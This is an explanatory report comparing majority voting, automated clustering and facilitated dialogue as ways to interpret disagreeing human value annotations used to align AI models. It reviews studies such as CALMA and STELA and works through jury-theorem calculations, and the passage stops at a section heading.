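# Dialogue, majority voting and automated clustering as ways to interpret differing value annotations in AI alignment

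## What value annotations are, and three ways to interpret them when they differ

A value annotation is a label or comment in which a person, called an annotator, says what value an AI system's answer shows or how well the answer respects a value. For example, an annotator might read a chatbot's reply to a question about immigration and label it "balanced" or "patronising", or rate its fairness two out of five. Companies and researchers collect these annotations for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with what people want and value. Annotators often label the same answer differently, so someone has to work out how to interpret their labels as a whole.

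When annotators give different labels, one way to interpret them is to keep the label that most annotators gave. Another is to use software to group similar labels or similar people. A third is to have the annotators meet and explain themselves. *CALMA* (Soni, Raman and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), a pilot study with one group of students and one of professionals, concluded that labels people write in their own words are best interpreted through dialogue rather than by automated clustering or majority vote. This report tests that conclusion and the reason given for it, which is that dialogue lets people clarify what they meant.

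### How human labels reach a model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes human feedback as the main means of making general-purpose models helpful and harmless, and also as a flawed proxy for good behaviour, limited by human error and bias. The usual technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback. An annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict such choices. It gives each answer a score *r*, and under the widely used Bradley–Terry formula the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

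$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, while an answer that leads by two points has about an 88% chance. The developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. The formula treats a 70% probability the same way whether everyone wavers and picks that answer 70% of the time, or seven people in ten firmly prefer it and three firmly prefer the other.

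Annotators can usually record more than which answer they prefer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes five-point scales that run from "A much better" to "B much better", eight-point scales that rule out ties, and 1-to-5 ratings of a single answer. Even with the eight-point scale, developers reduced each judgment to a binary signal before training the reward model, so a slight preference counted as much as a strong one. Free text carries the most information but is the hardest to use in training. Shan and Shao (2026) note in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that written critiques are expressive but hard to turn into a number.

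Their survey covers a family of methods that start from written criteria instead. For a prompt *x*, a rubric is a list of criteria *c*₁ to *c*ₖ, and an answer *y* earns the reward

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k} w_k \, s(c_k, x, y)$$

where *s* is the score on one criterion and *w* is that criterion's weight. A criterion of this sort is close to an axis, meaning a dimension, such as "cultural context", along which developers can judge or train a model's answers. People who write value labels in their own words can supply the axes in the first place. But if "unbiased" goes into the list before anyone has settled what it covers, whoever or whatever does the scoring will settle it for them.

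Developers use the same kinds of labels to grade finished models. They also get many preference labels from other AI systems. According to the textbook, nobody outside the labs knows what mix of human and AI preferences went into the latest models.

### Why labels differ

Annotators often disagree. For *Diverging Preferences* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues obtained the individual labels behind two public preference datasets. In one, four annotators compared each of 10,000 pairs of answers. They disagreed over which was better on about 39% of the pairs, leaving aside pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. In the other, which had 12,000 pairs and three to five annotators per pair, the share was 24%. The original public release of the second dataset left out the high-disagreement examples.

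Researchers have sorted the causes in several overlapping ways. Four matter here.

The simplest explanation for differing annotations is error. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) defines error as an annotator's failure to follow the instructions, often because they are tired or label by keyword instead of reading. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports a systematic case in DICES, a dataset in which 123 people rated the safety of 350 chatbot conversations. Raters were supposed to judge the chatbot's response, but some marked conversations unsafe because the *user* had behaved badly. One check for error is to ask the same person again later, since they should repeat a judgement they firmly hold but not a slip. Papers rarely report this check. Harvey and colleagues cite a count that found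 it in 56 of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers.

Sometimes the item is ambiguous. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a text containing a reclaimed slur. Whether it is hate speech depends on who wrote it, which may not be clear from the text alone. More context would help when it is available.

Annotations can also differ because annotators give the same word different meanings. In "Berlin decided…", Berlin could be labelled a place or an organisation, and either label is fine until somebody writes a rule. A ban on "offensive language" is similarly unclear about whether quoting such language in a lesson breaks the ban. Free-text labels are especially prone to this ambiguity because each annotator chooses both the word and its definition but usually writes down only the word.

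Finally, people hold different values. Two annotators can mean the same thing by "biased", see the same slant in the same sentence, and still disagree about whether it is harmful.

The last two causes, ambiguity and differing values, are hard to tell apart. In some DICES conversations the chatbot changed the subject instead of contradicting the user, and some raters called that unsafe. Oesterling and colleagues class this as ambiguity because the safety policy did not say whether deflection was good enough. They also describe a chatbot that replies kindly to a user who insists that the Earth is flat, then asks about Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to find the redirection unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. The researchers attribute this disagreement to differing values, although the chatbot's behaviour is nearly identical. They concede that the distinction is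 not sharp, since clarifying a vague policy often requires a moral choice. This is a difficulty for any method whose main claimed advantage is that it clarifies meanings before addressing values.

A small test in *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026) suggests that some disagreement between annotators is only apparent. Three annotators reviewed 47 English Reddit comments that they had already labelled for toxic implications, this time seeing each other's answers. They had originally given identical answers on between 34% and 82% of the comments, depending on the question. After they corrected slips and set aside cases where they accepted that the other answer was equally right, the figure was at least 72% on every question. They attributed most of the remaining disagreement to different but defensible readings. However, the sample favoured agreement, because the researchers included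 only comments on which the annotators already agreed about more basic matters, such as whether the comment might be toxic at all.

Evidence from preference data also suggests that annotators often disagree for reasons other than error. Zhang and colleagues judged that more than 75% of the disagreements they examined involved things like the length or complexity of the answers, or a prompt that left the task unclear, though they agreed only moderately with each other when sorting the causes. Mistaking such disagreement for error can harm annotators. Harvey and colleagues cite research on annotation managers who treated widespread disagreement as widespread error and refused to pay large numbers of annotators, when unclear instructions or unanswerable items were the more likely cause.

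### What a label means, and whose label counts

People often conflate two questions when interpreting differing annotations. The first is what the annotator was referring to and what standard they applied. The second is whose labels should count, and how much, when labels given after careful thought conflict.

Harvey and colleagues give a good reason to separate them. Ten people can all write "harmless" because the same vague instruction misled them, so agreement doesn't prove quality, though annotation teams tend to treat it as proof. Borrowing from measurement theory in the social sciences, they argue that a team should first define the concept, then build an instrument to measure it, apply the instrument and check the results. In that sequence, the team decides what the concept means at the start, and a vote comes near the end, after the labels have been collected.

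Weight is also complicated, because someone must choose the population. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, illustrate the problem with a hypothetical example of two groups of equal size. People in one group choose option A 80% of the time, and people in the other choose it 20% of the time. A model that swaps the two figures still matches the overall rate of 50%, but it misrepresents both groups.

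Majority voting only settles how much weight each annotation gets, by counting each person once and adopting the largest group's view. People propose dialogue mainly to work out what the annotations mean. After discussion, a group may know exactly what it disagrees about and still need to vote.

### The methods, step by step

For a majority vote, the researcher collects several labels for each item, counts them, keeps the most common one and discards the rest. The researcher also needs a rule for handling ties and, if annotators wrote their own labels, spelling variants.

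Label clustering is the automatic grouping of labels whose wording is similar in meaning. A language model first turns each distinct label into an embedding, a long list of numbers that places it as a point in space, so that phrases with similar uses land near each other. The program then measures the distance between labels, commonly as one minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors *u* and *v*:

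$$d(u,v) = 1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The clustering algorithm merges the closest pair of groups, recalculates the distances, and repeats until no two groups are closer than a threshold, which a person picks. *When Models Disagree* (2026), a study of how language models summarise public comments, set the threshold at 0.4, low enough to keep separate concerns apart and high enough to merge "Reduced food access" with "Reduces food access". A person or another model also has to name each group. When Oesterling and colleagues clustered safety concepts, they had GPT-4o name the groups, and it labelled "bullets" and "gunpowder" as "ammunition".

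Annotator clustering groups people whose labels or votes follow similar patterns. The program builds a table with a row for each annotator and a column for each item, then compares the rows. It needs many items per person, and it can find groups that no single item reveals.

Facilitated dialogue is a structured discussion in which annotators explain, compare and redefine their labels. Typically, each person labels alone first. The group then looks at all the labels, and members say which words in the answer prompted theirs. Next, they split, merge or rename labels and write definitions with examples. A final private rating can show who still disagrees.

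### Eleven people and one answer

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether rent control works. The chatbot replies that most economists think it shrinks the housing supply, calls the policy a market distortion, gives one sentence to the tenants who benefit, and cites three studies, all from American cities. Of the eleven people who label the answer, six write "neutral", three "biased" and two "incomplete".

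The three who wrote "biased" mean different things. Amira, who lives in Nairobi, objects that all the evidence is American. Bo objects that only one sentence is about tenants, while the rest make the case against rent control. Carla objects to the phrase "market distortion", which she reads as a judgment presented as a description. The two who wrote "incomplete" want evidence from other countries, as Amira does.

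A majority vote returns "neutral", with six of eleven, or 55%. The other five labels disappear.

Label clustering keeps the smaller groups but cannot separate the three complaints. The three "biased" labels are the same string, so they get the same vector and no distance threshold can split them. The program can group Amira with the two people who share her complaint only if the threshold is loose enough to merge "biased" with "incomplete", which would also bring in Bo and Carla. This is partly because the labels are single words. If each annotator had added a sentence of explanation, the program could have compared the sentences and might well have matched Amira with the people who share her complaint.

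Annotator clustering only reproduces the three labels when it has one answer to work from, but over fifty answers it could find annotators who repeatedly object to the same ones. If Amira and the two annotators who labelled the answer "incomplete" keep criticising the same America-centred answers, a program that records only who criticised what will group them. Someone would still have to read the answers to learn what the group has in common.

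In a facilitated dialogue, the annotators find that "biased" covers three different complaints, and that Amira's matches "incomplete". Suppose four of the six who wrote "neutral" explain that they meant only that the answer recommends no policy. They can accept Amira's point without changing their own view. This is a resolvable disagreement, which ends when the parties exchange reasons or clarify terms. The other two tell Bo that an answer *should* give more room to the view most economists hold, and Bo still disagrees. Bo and these two have reached meta-agreement, which means they agree on what the dispute is about but not on the answer. How to train the chatbot on that point is still undecided.

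The example favors dialogue because it includes hidden meanings that a conversation can uncover. A real Carla might keep quiet, or defer to ten people who see nothing wrong with the phrase. She might also be mistaken about her own reasons. Oesterling and colleagues prefer to infer each annotator's rules from the labels, citing psychological research in which people often could not accurately report how they had reached a decision.

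### Keeping every label

Another option is not to choose a single label. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) recounts that dataset builders traditionally assumed that each item has one correct label and that disagreement is noise. Later work undermined this assumption, including a study of language inference in which disagreement persisted as more ratings came in. Perspectivism is the view that an item can have several valid labels and that datasets should keep them. A perspectivist dataset would store all eleven rent-control labels, or at least their shares (55% neutral, 27% biased, 18% incomplete).

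In *The Consensus Trap*, a review of 346 papers, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) argue that statistical methods for cleaning up labels mistake pluralism for error. In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) want dataset builders to preserve legitimate variation as an end in itself, while still removing plain mistakes. They accept that some settings require one decision, and offer the courts as a model, where judges issue a binding ruling by majority vote and record the dissents. Preserving every label gives weight to every annotation, but it does little to show what each annotator meant, because the stored 27% still groups Amira, Bo and Carla under one word.

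### Standards of comparison

Clarity of meaning is the degree to which someone who was not there could apply the resulting label or axis to a new answer as the annotators intended. Scale is the number of annotators and answers a method can handle for a given amount of time and money. A computer can count a million votes in moments, whereas an hour-long discussion of one answer among eleven people takes eleven hours of work. Survival of minority views means that a considered judgment remains visible in the result, preferably with its reason, even when fewer annotators hold it than hold a competing one. Accidental choices, such as clicking the wrong button, are not considered judgments.

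## Small-group studies in which participants discussed their annotations

Developers themselves usually choose the criteria for judging a model's answers. In 2021, researchers at the AI company Anthropic settled on "helpful, honest, and harmless" partly because the words were simple and memorable, and other companies adopted them with small changes. *Desired behaviors*, a review of how machine learning researchers treat ethics, criticises that justification as circular. A few research teams instead ask small groups of people to describe in their own words what is good or bad about a model's answers, and then to discuss what they wrote. One of these studies, CALMA, claims that dialogue is the best way to interpret such annotations.

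### How CALMA works

Soni and colleagues wanted to find axes for one use of a language model while steering the participants as little as possible. They based CALMA on grounded theory, a social science method in which researchers build categories from the material they collect instead of starting with a list. Researchers normally do the labelling, called coding, themselves, but in CALMA the participants do it.

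The pilot was about a history tutor for high school students. One group had 11 MIT students, all US citizens, and the other had 15 working professionals from India. Both groups went through four stages.

In the first stage, *Familiarize*, participants learned what the model was for and how to code text. The researchers took their examples from an unrelated subject to avoid suggesting labels, but the training still affected the results. Early on, participants wrote labels such as "summary", "introduction" and "conclusion", which name parts of an answer rather than values in it. Labels about values emerged as the researchers improved the training. People don't seem to find it natural to identify values in a paragraph of history. *Aligning AI Systems with Human Values*, by Ziegfeld, Kox and colleagues, reports the same difficulty in a pilot workshop about a health app. The three participants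 found values hard to name, so the facilitator turned their remarks into value terms and checked the wording with them where possible.

In the second stage, *Interact*, participants chatted with the model about any historical topic they liked. The MIT students asked about the assassinations of John F. Kennedy and Malcolm X, the American South and the Middle East. The Indian professionals asked about ancient civilisations, colonial rule and Kashmir. The model had instructions to help students in India, so only the Indian professionals were judging a tutor meant for their own country.

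In *Reflect*, participants coded their own conversations, plus a few shared answers that let the researchers compare people. They first labelled the explicit and implied values they saw in the model's behaviour (initial coding), then refined those labels and grouped related ones (focused coding).

The last stage, *Discuss*, brought each group together to agree on the attributes that matter most in a history tutor.

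### What participants wrote on their own

All the MIT students labelled the same short answer about Thanksgiving. It described the holiday as a harvest festival, listed the food, and traced the tradition to a meal that the Pilgrims, early European settlers, shared with the Wampanoag in 1621. The labels included "neutral but nuanced", "factual", "dry", "incomplete", "racially biased" and "American viewpoint". A majority vote would treat these as competing alternatives, even though several can be true at once. An answer can be dry, factual and incomplete, and somebody who labels it "factual" hasn't denied that it takes an American viewpoint.

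Both groups also used the word "bias", but they applied it to different things. The Indian professionals emphasised religious and colonial bias, while the MIT students were more concerned with race and cultural framing, including how the model wrote about slavery and Indigenous people. Soni and colleagues argue that adding up such labels without their context hides these distinctions and leaves researchers to interpret the labels using their own assumptions. They therefore want participants to define their labels in conversation, using examples.

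The "bias" example supports dialogue less than it first appears to. Participants wrote these labels alone, before any discussion, and many already specify the kind of bias, such as "religious bias", "Western bias", "US bias" and "authority bias". It was the researchers who compared the groups, by setting the two lists of labels side by side. A clustering program could probably have separated "religious bias" from "US bias" too.

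Other labels are harder to interpret. "Bias to natives" could mean that an answer favours Native Americans or that it is prejudiced against them, and "bias to slavery" is ambiguous in the same way. Participants in both groups also wrote just "bias" or "biased". Reading the model's answer might clarify some of these labels, but for the rest, someone would have to ask the person who wrote the label.

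### The discussion, segment by segment

Before the meeting, each participant received their own conversations and labels, a summary of the topics the group had explored, and a word cloud showing how often the group had used each word. An optional video explained how the results could feed into model training. The meeting had five segments.

1. Each participant chose and defined three top attributes, and the definitions went onto a shared online whiteboard.
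2. The group explored a map of its labels, which the researchers had arranged by similarity of meaning. "Balanced", "diplomatic" and "nuanced" sat close together, as did "biased" and "one-sided".
3. Each participant presented their three attributes and explained what they meant by them, drawing on their own conversations with the model.
4. The group discussed the labels, agreed on a set of axes, defined them and attached examples of model answers. It then ranked its top three and top five.
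5. Each participant separately rated their agreement with the group's definitions on a five-point scale and submitted a personal ranking.

The order makes sense because people commit to a view before hearing anyone else's, everybody speaks at least once, and the researchers can compare the first and last rankings to see what the discussion changed.

Soni and colleagues quote some discussion that provided the kind of clarification they hoped for. In one exchange, participants wondered whether to merge "fact" and "citation", since any factual claim should come with a source. Someone pointed out that students also need to know which ideology an interpretation comes from, and suggested making "school of thought" a separate attribute. A program that measures the distance between labels might have merged or separated the same words, but it would not have identified students' need to know the ideology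 as a reason for doing so.

In another exchange, about geography, one comment was that a US high school student who asks about the first president should obviously hear about George Washington. The invention of printing seemed different, because the subject is more universal and printing in Korea and China came before Gutenberg's press. The participants had found a disagreement about when local context should matter, which is hard to infer from a label such as "American viewpoint" alone.

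### The axes each group produced

The MIT students ended with six axes and the Indian professionals with eleven. The table uses Soni and colleagues' pairings, with shortened definitions.

| MIT students | Indian professionals |
|---|---|
| **Cultural context:** adds context to facts and distinguishes majority from minority perspectives | **Inclusive:** includes different perspectives, such as coloniser and colonised |
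| **Source:** uses varied sources or says where the answer comes from | **Fact/power:** makes accurate, cited claims and indicates how sources align with power |
| **Empathy:** shows understanding of the user's feelings and community | **Emotion:** is kind towards the user and the subject |
| **Comprehension level:** matches the user's reading level | **Complexity:** can give the same answer at several levels |
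| **Localization:** local or global scope | **Specificity:** is concrete and covers all key aspects |
| **Confidence level:** admits gaps in its information | **Misleading:** avoids oversimplifying to the point of misinformation |
| | **Five more:** prescriptive, schools of thought, completeness, citation, wrong premise |

Neither list has an axis called "bias". More specific requirements replaced it, such as distinguishing minority from majority perspectives on an event. This is probably the pilot's best evidence that discussion helped, because someone who missed the meeting could check an answer for minority perspectives more reliably than for "bias". However, the paper doesn't trace how "bias" became these axes, and some of the change may have happened during focused coding, when people worked alone.

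The Indian professionals' labels emphasised religious bias, yet none of their eleven axes mentions religion. Race is similarly absent from the MIT definitions. The participants may have thought that the broader axes covered these concerns, or the groups may have dropped them when choosing what was most relevant. There is no record of which labels each group dropped or who had wanted to keep them, so the pilot can't show whether minority views were preserved.

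The definitions vary in clarity too. "Comprehension level" is easy to apply, but some definitions in the Indian list overlap. "Specificity" and "completeness" both require an answer to cover all key aspects of the matter, and "citation" is listed separately from "fact/power" even though "fact/power" already requires cited claims. Soni and colleagues attribute some of this to lost time, since technical problems cut into the Indian group's online session and having twelve people left less opportunity to work on the wording.

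The definition of "localization" ends with the question of whether the model should give only information relevant to the user's location or also offer global context. The MIT students had agreed that geographic scope matters but not on what it should be, which is a small case of meta-agreement. CALMA aims only to identify the axes, and leaves later work to decide where along an axis a model should sit. One participant found it hard to separate identifying an axis from choosing a position on it, because taking a side makes people notice a value.

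### Does the pilot support its conclusion?

Soni and colleagues conclude that the range of annotations that grounded methods produce "is best interpreted through dialogue rather than automated clustering or majority voting". The claim covers only labels that people write freely, so it doesn't imply that annotators should discuss every five-point fairness rating.

Even this limited claim goes beyond the evidence, because the researchers did not also derive axes from either group's labels by voting or clustering. A fair test would derive three sets of axes from the same labels, one each by dialogue, voting and clustering. People who had not taken part would then apply each set to new answers, and the test would measure how consistently they did so and how well their judgments matched what the original annotators had meant. The original annotators could also say which of their concerns each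 set had left out.

Without such a comparison, CALMA is a case report. It shows that the procedure is workable, since people without special expertise produced usable axes, and that a problem exists, since "bias" turned out to have several meanings. Case reports are also good at revealing practical difficulties. They can't establish that one method works better than another, because nobody knows what the same people would have produced with a different method.

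CALMA also combined dialogue with elements of voting and clustering. A word cloud showed participants which words were most frequent, the same kind of information that majority voting uses. The map of labels did much of what label clustering does, but left participants free to draw the boundaries between groups. After the discussion, the group ranked its axes. If the pilot supports any approach, it is a combination in which software arranges the labels, people explain and rename them, and a ranking determines which ones come first.

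Because of scheduling conflicts, only six of the 11 MIT students and 12 of the 15 Indian professionals took part in the discussions, so some people were not there to explain their labels. The MIT students met in person and said that the format helped them reach consensus. The Indian professionals met online and were divided about the format. Some blamed a shortage of time and others their own inflexibility. More time might have helped the first group, but those who saw themselves as inflexible may simply disagree. It is hard to say why the students and professionals had different experiences, because group size, format, time and nationality all differed at once.

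Both groups had a disproportionate number of men. Soni and colleagues warn that discussions can reproduce the power relations of the wider society, and suggest smaller sessions for people whose views a larger group might crowd out. The pilot could have helped show how serious this problem was, because participants rated the final definitions separately and ranked the attributes both before and after talking. However, the paper gives no results from the ratings or from the comparison of rankings, so readers cannot tell whether everyone privately endorsed the axes or some participants had given up arguing.

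For larger studies, Soni and colleagues suggest clustering responses by their embeddings or training classifiers on participants' labels. For bigger discussions, they mention platforms such as Polis and Wikibench, along with voting and other forms of aggregation. These proposals fit the evidence better than treating dialogue as a strict alternative to voting and clustering.

### STELA: discussion by participants, rules by researchers

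An earlier project, *STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), used discussion without asking participants to agree. The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, held eight online focus groups between December 2022 and March 2023, when chatbots were new to most people. They recruited 44 people from four historically marginalised communities in the United States: 12 women, nine Latina, Latino or Latinx people, 11 African Americans and 12 Southeast Asians. Each community had two groups of four to six people.

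Participants annotated prepared conversations rather than chatting with a model themselves. Experts on hateful speech first listed themes that mattered to each community, such as stereotypes about hygiene or immigration status. The researchers then used a language model to generate conversations on those themes and picked ambiguous ones, partly to spare participants needless abuse and partly because a group has little to discuss when an answer is obviously harmless or toxic. In one conversation, a user from rural Southeast Asia asks about a scholarship, and the chatbot replies that the user is no longer "underprivileged" after five years as a software engineer.

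Before the session, each participant rated six to nine conversations for appropriateness on a seven-point scale and wrote down their reasons. A professional moderator then led a 90-minute discussion in which participants explained their ratings and responded to each other. After discussing each conversation, they rated it again anonymously. In the first session for each community, the moderator also asked which themes were missing, and the researchers incorporated the answers into the second session.

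Two of the researchers then turned the comments into rules without the participants. For example, when somebody said that an answer "came off as judgmental and mean", the researchers wrote that the chatbot should not be rude or judgemental towards the user. They kept rules that only one of them had spotted, and merged rules that came up in several groups, such as three versions of a rule against making assumptions about the user. Four outside experts then checked the wording against what participants had said. The result was 38 rules.

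This procedure gives minority views more weight than a vote would, because a concern could become a rule without majority support. Some rules came from a single community. Latino participants wanted the chatbot to avoid the term "illegal aliens", and African American participants did not want it to infer race from skin colour. The drawback is that the rules can conflict, and Bergman and colleagues acknowledge that someone still has to decide which take precedence. They also doubt that annotators would find all of the rules easy to apply. One rule requires the chatbot to present several perspectives on political issues but also to say clearly when one side has much stronger factual support, and annotators will differ on when that is the case.

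Bergman and colleagues compared the STELA rules with the published rules for three chatbots of the time: Anthropic's Claude, DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2. They sorted all the rules into ten categories, allowing a rule to count in more than one. Impartiality accounted for 21% of the STELA total, 4% of Sparrow's and none of the other two. Avoiding harm made up 11% of the STELA total, but between 30% and 73% of the developers'. STELA participants also put more weight on factual claims with sources, but their rules did not cover human rights in general, which Claude's and Llama 2's did, or long-term risks from AI, which Claude's did.

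These differences may not be due to discussion, because the developers' rules came from different people, who were answering a different question. No one would expect a focus group on ambiguous remarks about ethnicity to produce a rule on existential risk. The study did collect the data needed to isolate the effect of discussion, since participants had written down their reasons beforehand. The researchers could have drawn up one set of rules from those notes and another from the discussions, but the article does not make that comparison or report how much participants' ratings changed.

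The transcripts do show that reasons can add useful detail to ratings. In one conversation, a chatbot attributed the under-representation of African Americans in tech to unequal access to computers and the internet. A participant called this "partly correct" and explained that it ignored the poorer services that states provide to Black schools. A developer could not have learned what to fix from a rating of four out of seven. But this is one person's comment on one answer, and the participant might have explained it just as well in writing.

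Bergman and colleagues describe STELA as neither fully deliberative nor fully participatory, because participants did not have to reach a consensus and did not write the rules. STELA's participants had to trust researchers to interpret what they said, with experts as a check, whereas in CALMA the people who wrote the labels also wrote the definitions.

### Reflection without a group

A group may be unnecessary if much of the benefit comes from asking people for their reasons. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) had 30 online crowd workers, each working alone, explain their judgments, then interviewed five of them. In this practice, which they call reflexive annotating, annotators consider how their background and experience shape a judgment while they are making it.

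Workers first stated their ethnicity, gender and any disability, then noted how these had affected their lives. In the main part of the task, they rated the fairness of two advertisements, one for a secretarial job and one for a beauty product. They then went back through each text, highlighted the passages that had influenced them, attached the aspects of their identity that seemed relevant, and wrote a short explanation.

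The explanations showed differences that a rating would have hidden. The beauty advertisement promised readers "the flawless fairness you truly deserve". One woman wrote that the line made her feel good because she was unhappy with her skin. Another took it to mean that she was not pretty enough for society. A reader could understand this difference without the two women having to meet.

Reflection could also change a judgment. One worker rated the job advertisement "very fair", but when prompted to look again, she noticed that it asked for native English speakers and wrote that this could exclude bilingual people who spoke English perfectly. She reconsidered without the discussion that people often credit for such second thoughts.

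Other explanations remained unclear. One worker highlighted the word "exclusive" and wrote only that the text used it, so she may have liked the word or objected to it. Another criticised an advertisement mainly for making people on low incomes feel left out, but tagged the comment "gender". A third noted that the job advertisement considered women's input, but did not say whether she approved. In her interview, she explained only after a follow-up question that she did approve and had thought this too obvious to mention. The question came from a single interviewer, and anyone could have asked it.

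Workers who reflected alone couldn't discover that someone else used a word differently, and asking them more questions wouldn't have changed that. They therefore had no reason to split a label, merge two labels or agree on a definition. A researcher who wants a shared set of axes has to do this for them, as in STELA, or bring them together.

It doesn't save participants much time either. Workers took 32 minutes on average for two texts, or 16 minutes per text, including the introductory exercises. STELA participants spent about two hours on six to nine conversations, or roughly 13 to 20 minutes per conversation, not counting the moderator's and researchers' time. The main saving is in scheduling, since participants don't have to be free at the same time.

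Some workers also found the exercise unpleasant. One recalled painful childhood memories of trying to fit in, and another felt guilty about the advantages of being white. Others put in little effort; one explanation was just the word "Women". Anonymity helped at least one worker, who was more comfortable typing alone at a computer. Arzberger and colleagues suggest reserving the method for high-stakes or morally complex cases. They had no comparison group that rated the texts without the exercises, and they chose texts full of cues about fairness. The study therefore can't show how often ordinary annotators would reconsider.

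### When groups sort the labels themselves

In *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) asked 12 researchers to keep a diary of times when a language model's response did not fit their needs. The participants then met in four workshops of about three hours. They shared their entries, worked out individually why each incident had mattered, and sorted the incidents into clusters by discussion, without a list of values to guide them.

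One participant had asked a chatbot how to protect people who became distressed during a study. It replied that excluding people in a mental health crisis would conflict with the study's focus on lived experience. The participant's group later adopted the goal of a model that supports careful, reflective research with vulnerable people. Clustering by the wording of the diary entries might have placed this incident with others about research design, whereas the group could sort it by what was at stake.

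Some workshop participants also preferred not to use the model at all when it conflicted with their values, a response that no label for a model's answer covers. Each group had to choose a single kind of problem for the second half of the session and did no further work on the others. The researchers mainly analysed what participants wrote and drew, and did not systematically code the transcripts, so their results show little about how the groups made their choices or whether anyone objected.

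The second study followed the same annotators through repeated rounds, which makes the effect of group discussion easier to see. In *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI*, Rizvi (2025) had six people label social media posts for hostility towards autistic people. After each round, they discussed the sentences they had disagreed on, and the research team revised the labels and instructions. On a scale where zero is the agreement expected by chance and one is perfect agreement, their agreement started at about −0.3, rose to 0.2 in the second round, and later reached a moderate level.

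Discussion was one of several changes. The annotators also received clearer definitions, a glossary and different sets of labels, and each round used new sentences. Rizvi links large gains in agreement to a narrower task. Annotators had fewer ways to disagree because they no longer had to separate hostility towards autistic people from hostility towards disabled people in general, or explicit hostility from implicit.

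The group discussions revealed problems with the instructions and changed some annotators' minds. At first, the annotators considered a sentence that described autistic children's responses as "atypical" to be implicitly hostile. After discussing the idea that one kind of brain is normal and others deviate from it, they called the sentence explicitly hostile and asked for a way to correct earlier labels.

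Working together also had drawbacks. Annotators felt less confident about calling a sentence "not ableist" in front of others, and tended to choose "unrelated" instead. In an earlier round, half of them had individually labelled certain sentences as ableist but not specifically anti-autistic. As a group, they labelled all of those sentences "explicitly anti-autistic". Annotators who had wanted finer distinctions when working alone preferred two labels in the group.

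Two labels are easier to apply, but they can misrepresent what people meant. Under the simplified scheme, a sentence that needs more context counts as "not anti-autistic", even if it may be a veiled insult. Annotators could also label an autistic person's affectionate use of a reclaimed slur as hostile if they don't know who wrote it. Rizvi also warns against settling the remaining disagreements by majority vote, because autistic annotators may recognise hostility that others miss and still be outnumbered.

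## What majority voting and clustering preserve in theory

Rizvi worries that annotators who recognise hostility that others miss will be outvoted. The size of their group and the number of people who label each item determine exactly how often this happens. Other mathematical results show when a majority is likely to be right and what a reward model learns from people who disagree. The theory of clustering is mostly about the choices a person has to make before the software can sort anything.

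### When a majority finds the right answer

The French mathematician Condorcet published the best-known argument for majority voting in 1785. Condorcet's jury theorem concerns a yes-or-no question with a correct answer. It assumes that every voter has the same probability *p* of being right, that *p* is above one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently of each other. The majority of an odd-sized group then becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and its reliability approaches 100%. For *n* voters, the probability is

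$$P(\text{majority right}) = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

If five annotators are each independently right 60% of the time, the chance that exactly three are right is 34.6%, exactly four 25.9%, and all five 7.8%, so the majority is right 68% of the time. With 25 annotators the majority is right 85% of the time, and with 101 about 98%. But if each annotator is right only 40% of the time, a majority of five is right 32% of the time, and adding more annotators lowers that figure further.

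Independence is the harder assumption to defend. Annotators who never meet still read the same instructions and the same chatbot answer, and they often share a language and a culture. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* calls such shared influences "common causes" and explains that they usually push errors in the same direction. For example, if a chatbot invents a convincing reference, all five annotators may believe it.

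Dietrich and Spiekermann's handbook chapter *Jury Theorems* replaces Condorcet's assumptions with weaker ones that allow for misleading cases. Suppose annotators are right 70% of the time on the 80% of items that are straightforward, but only 30% of the time on the 20% that are misleading. One annotator is then right 62% of the time overall, and a majority of five is right 70% of the time. Larger panels do better still, but none gets beyond 80%, because a huge panel is almost always wrong about the misleading items.

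The theorem also helps in thinking about influence. If each voter sometimes copies an opinion leader, a very large group remains almost certain to be right only while the chance of copying is below 1 − 1/(2*p*). For voters who are right 60% of the time, that limit is one in six. Above it, the group is wrong whenever the leader is. But people who exchange information may become better judges, which Dietrich and Spiekermann count in favour of deliberation. Raising *p* from 60% to 70% would raise the accuracy of a five-person majority from 68% to 84%.

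### The same arithmetic without a right answer

All of this depends on the question having a correct answer. Some critics of jury theorems argue that political choices concern values, so voters have no truth to track. Dietrich and Spiekermann think whether there is a truth to track depends partly on the question, since asking people what they prefer is different from asking what would be better for the country. Annotation questions vary in the same way. "Does this answer misquote the study?" has a correct answer, while "Which answer do you like more?" is about taste. "Is this answer biased?" could be either kind of question until someone defines "biased".

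Suppose that 20% of a large pool of annotators share a considered standard by which certain jokes are demeaning, and the other 80% find the same jokes harmless. Five randomly chosen annotators label each joke. The 20% decide the label only when at least three of the five come from their group, and the probability of that is

$$10(0.2)^3(0.8)^2 + 5(0.2)^4(0.8) + (0.2)^5 \approx 0.058$$

A fifth of the pool therefore decides about 6% of the labels. It would decide 20% with a single annotator per joke and about 1% with eleven. Hiring more annotators is the usual remedy for error, but here it further reduces the minority's influence on the labels. The formula is Condorcet's, with *p* set to 0.2.

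A dataset that kept the individual labels would still show the disagreement on 67% of the jokes, the share labeled by at least one person from the minority. The calculation also assumes that the two groups disagree about every item. If they disagree about only one item in ten, voting loses nothing on the other nine, so the loss in real datasets has to be measured.

### When consistent dissent looks like unreliability

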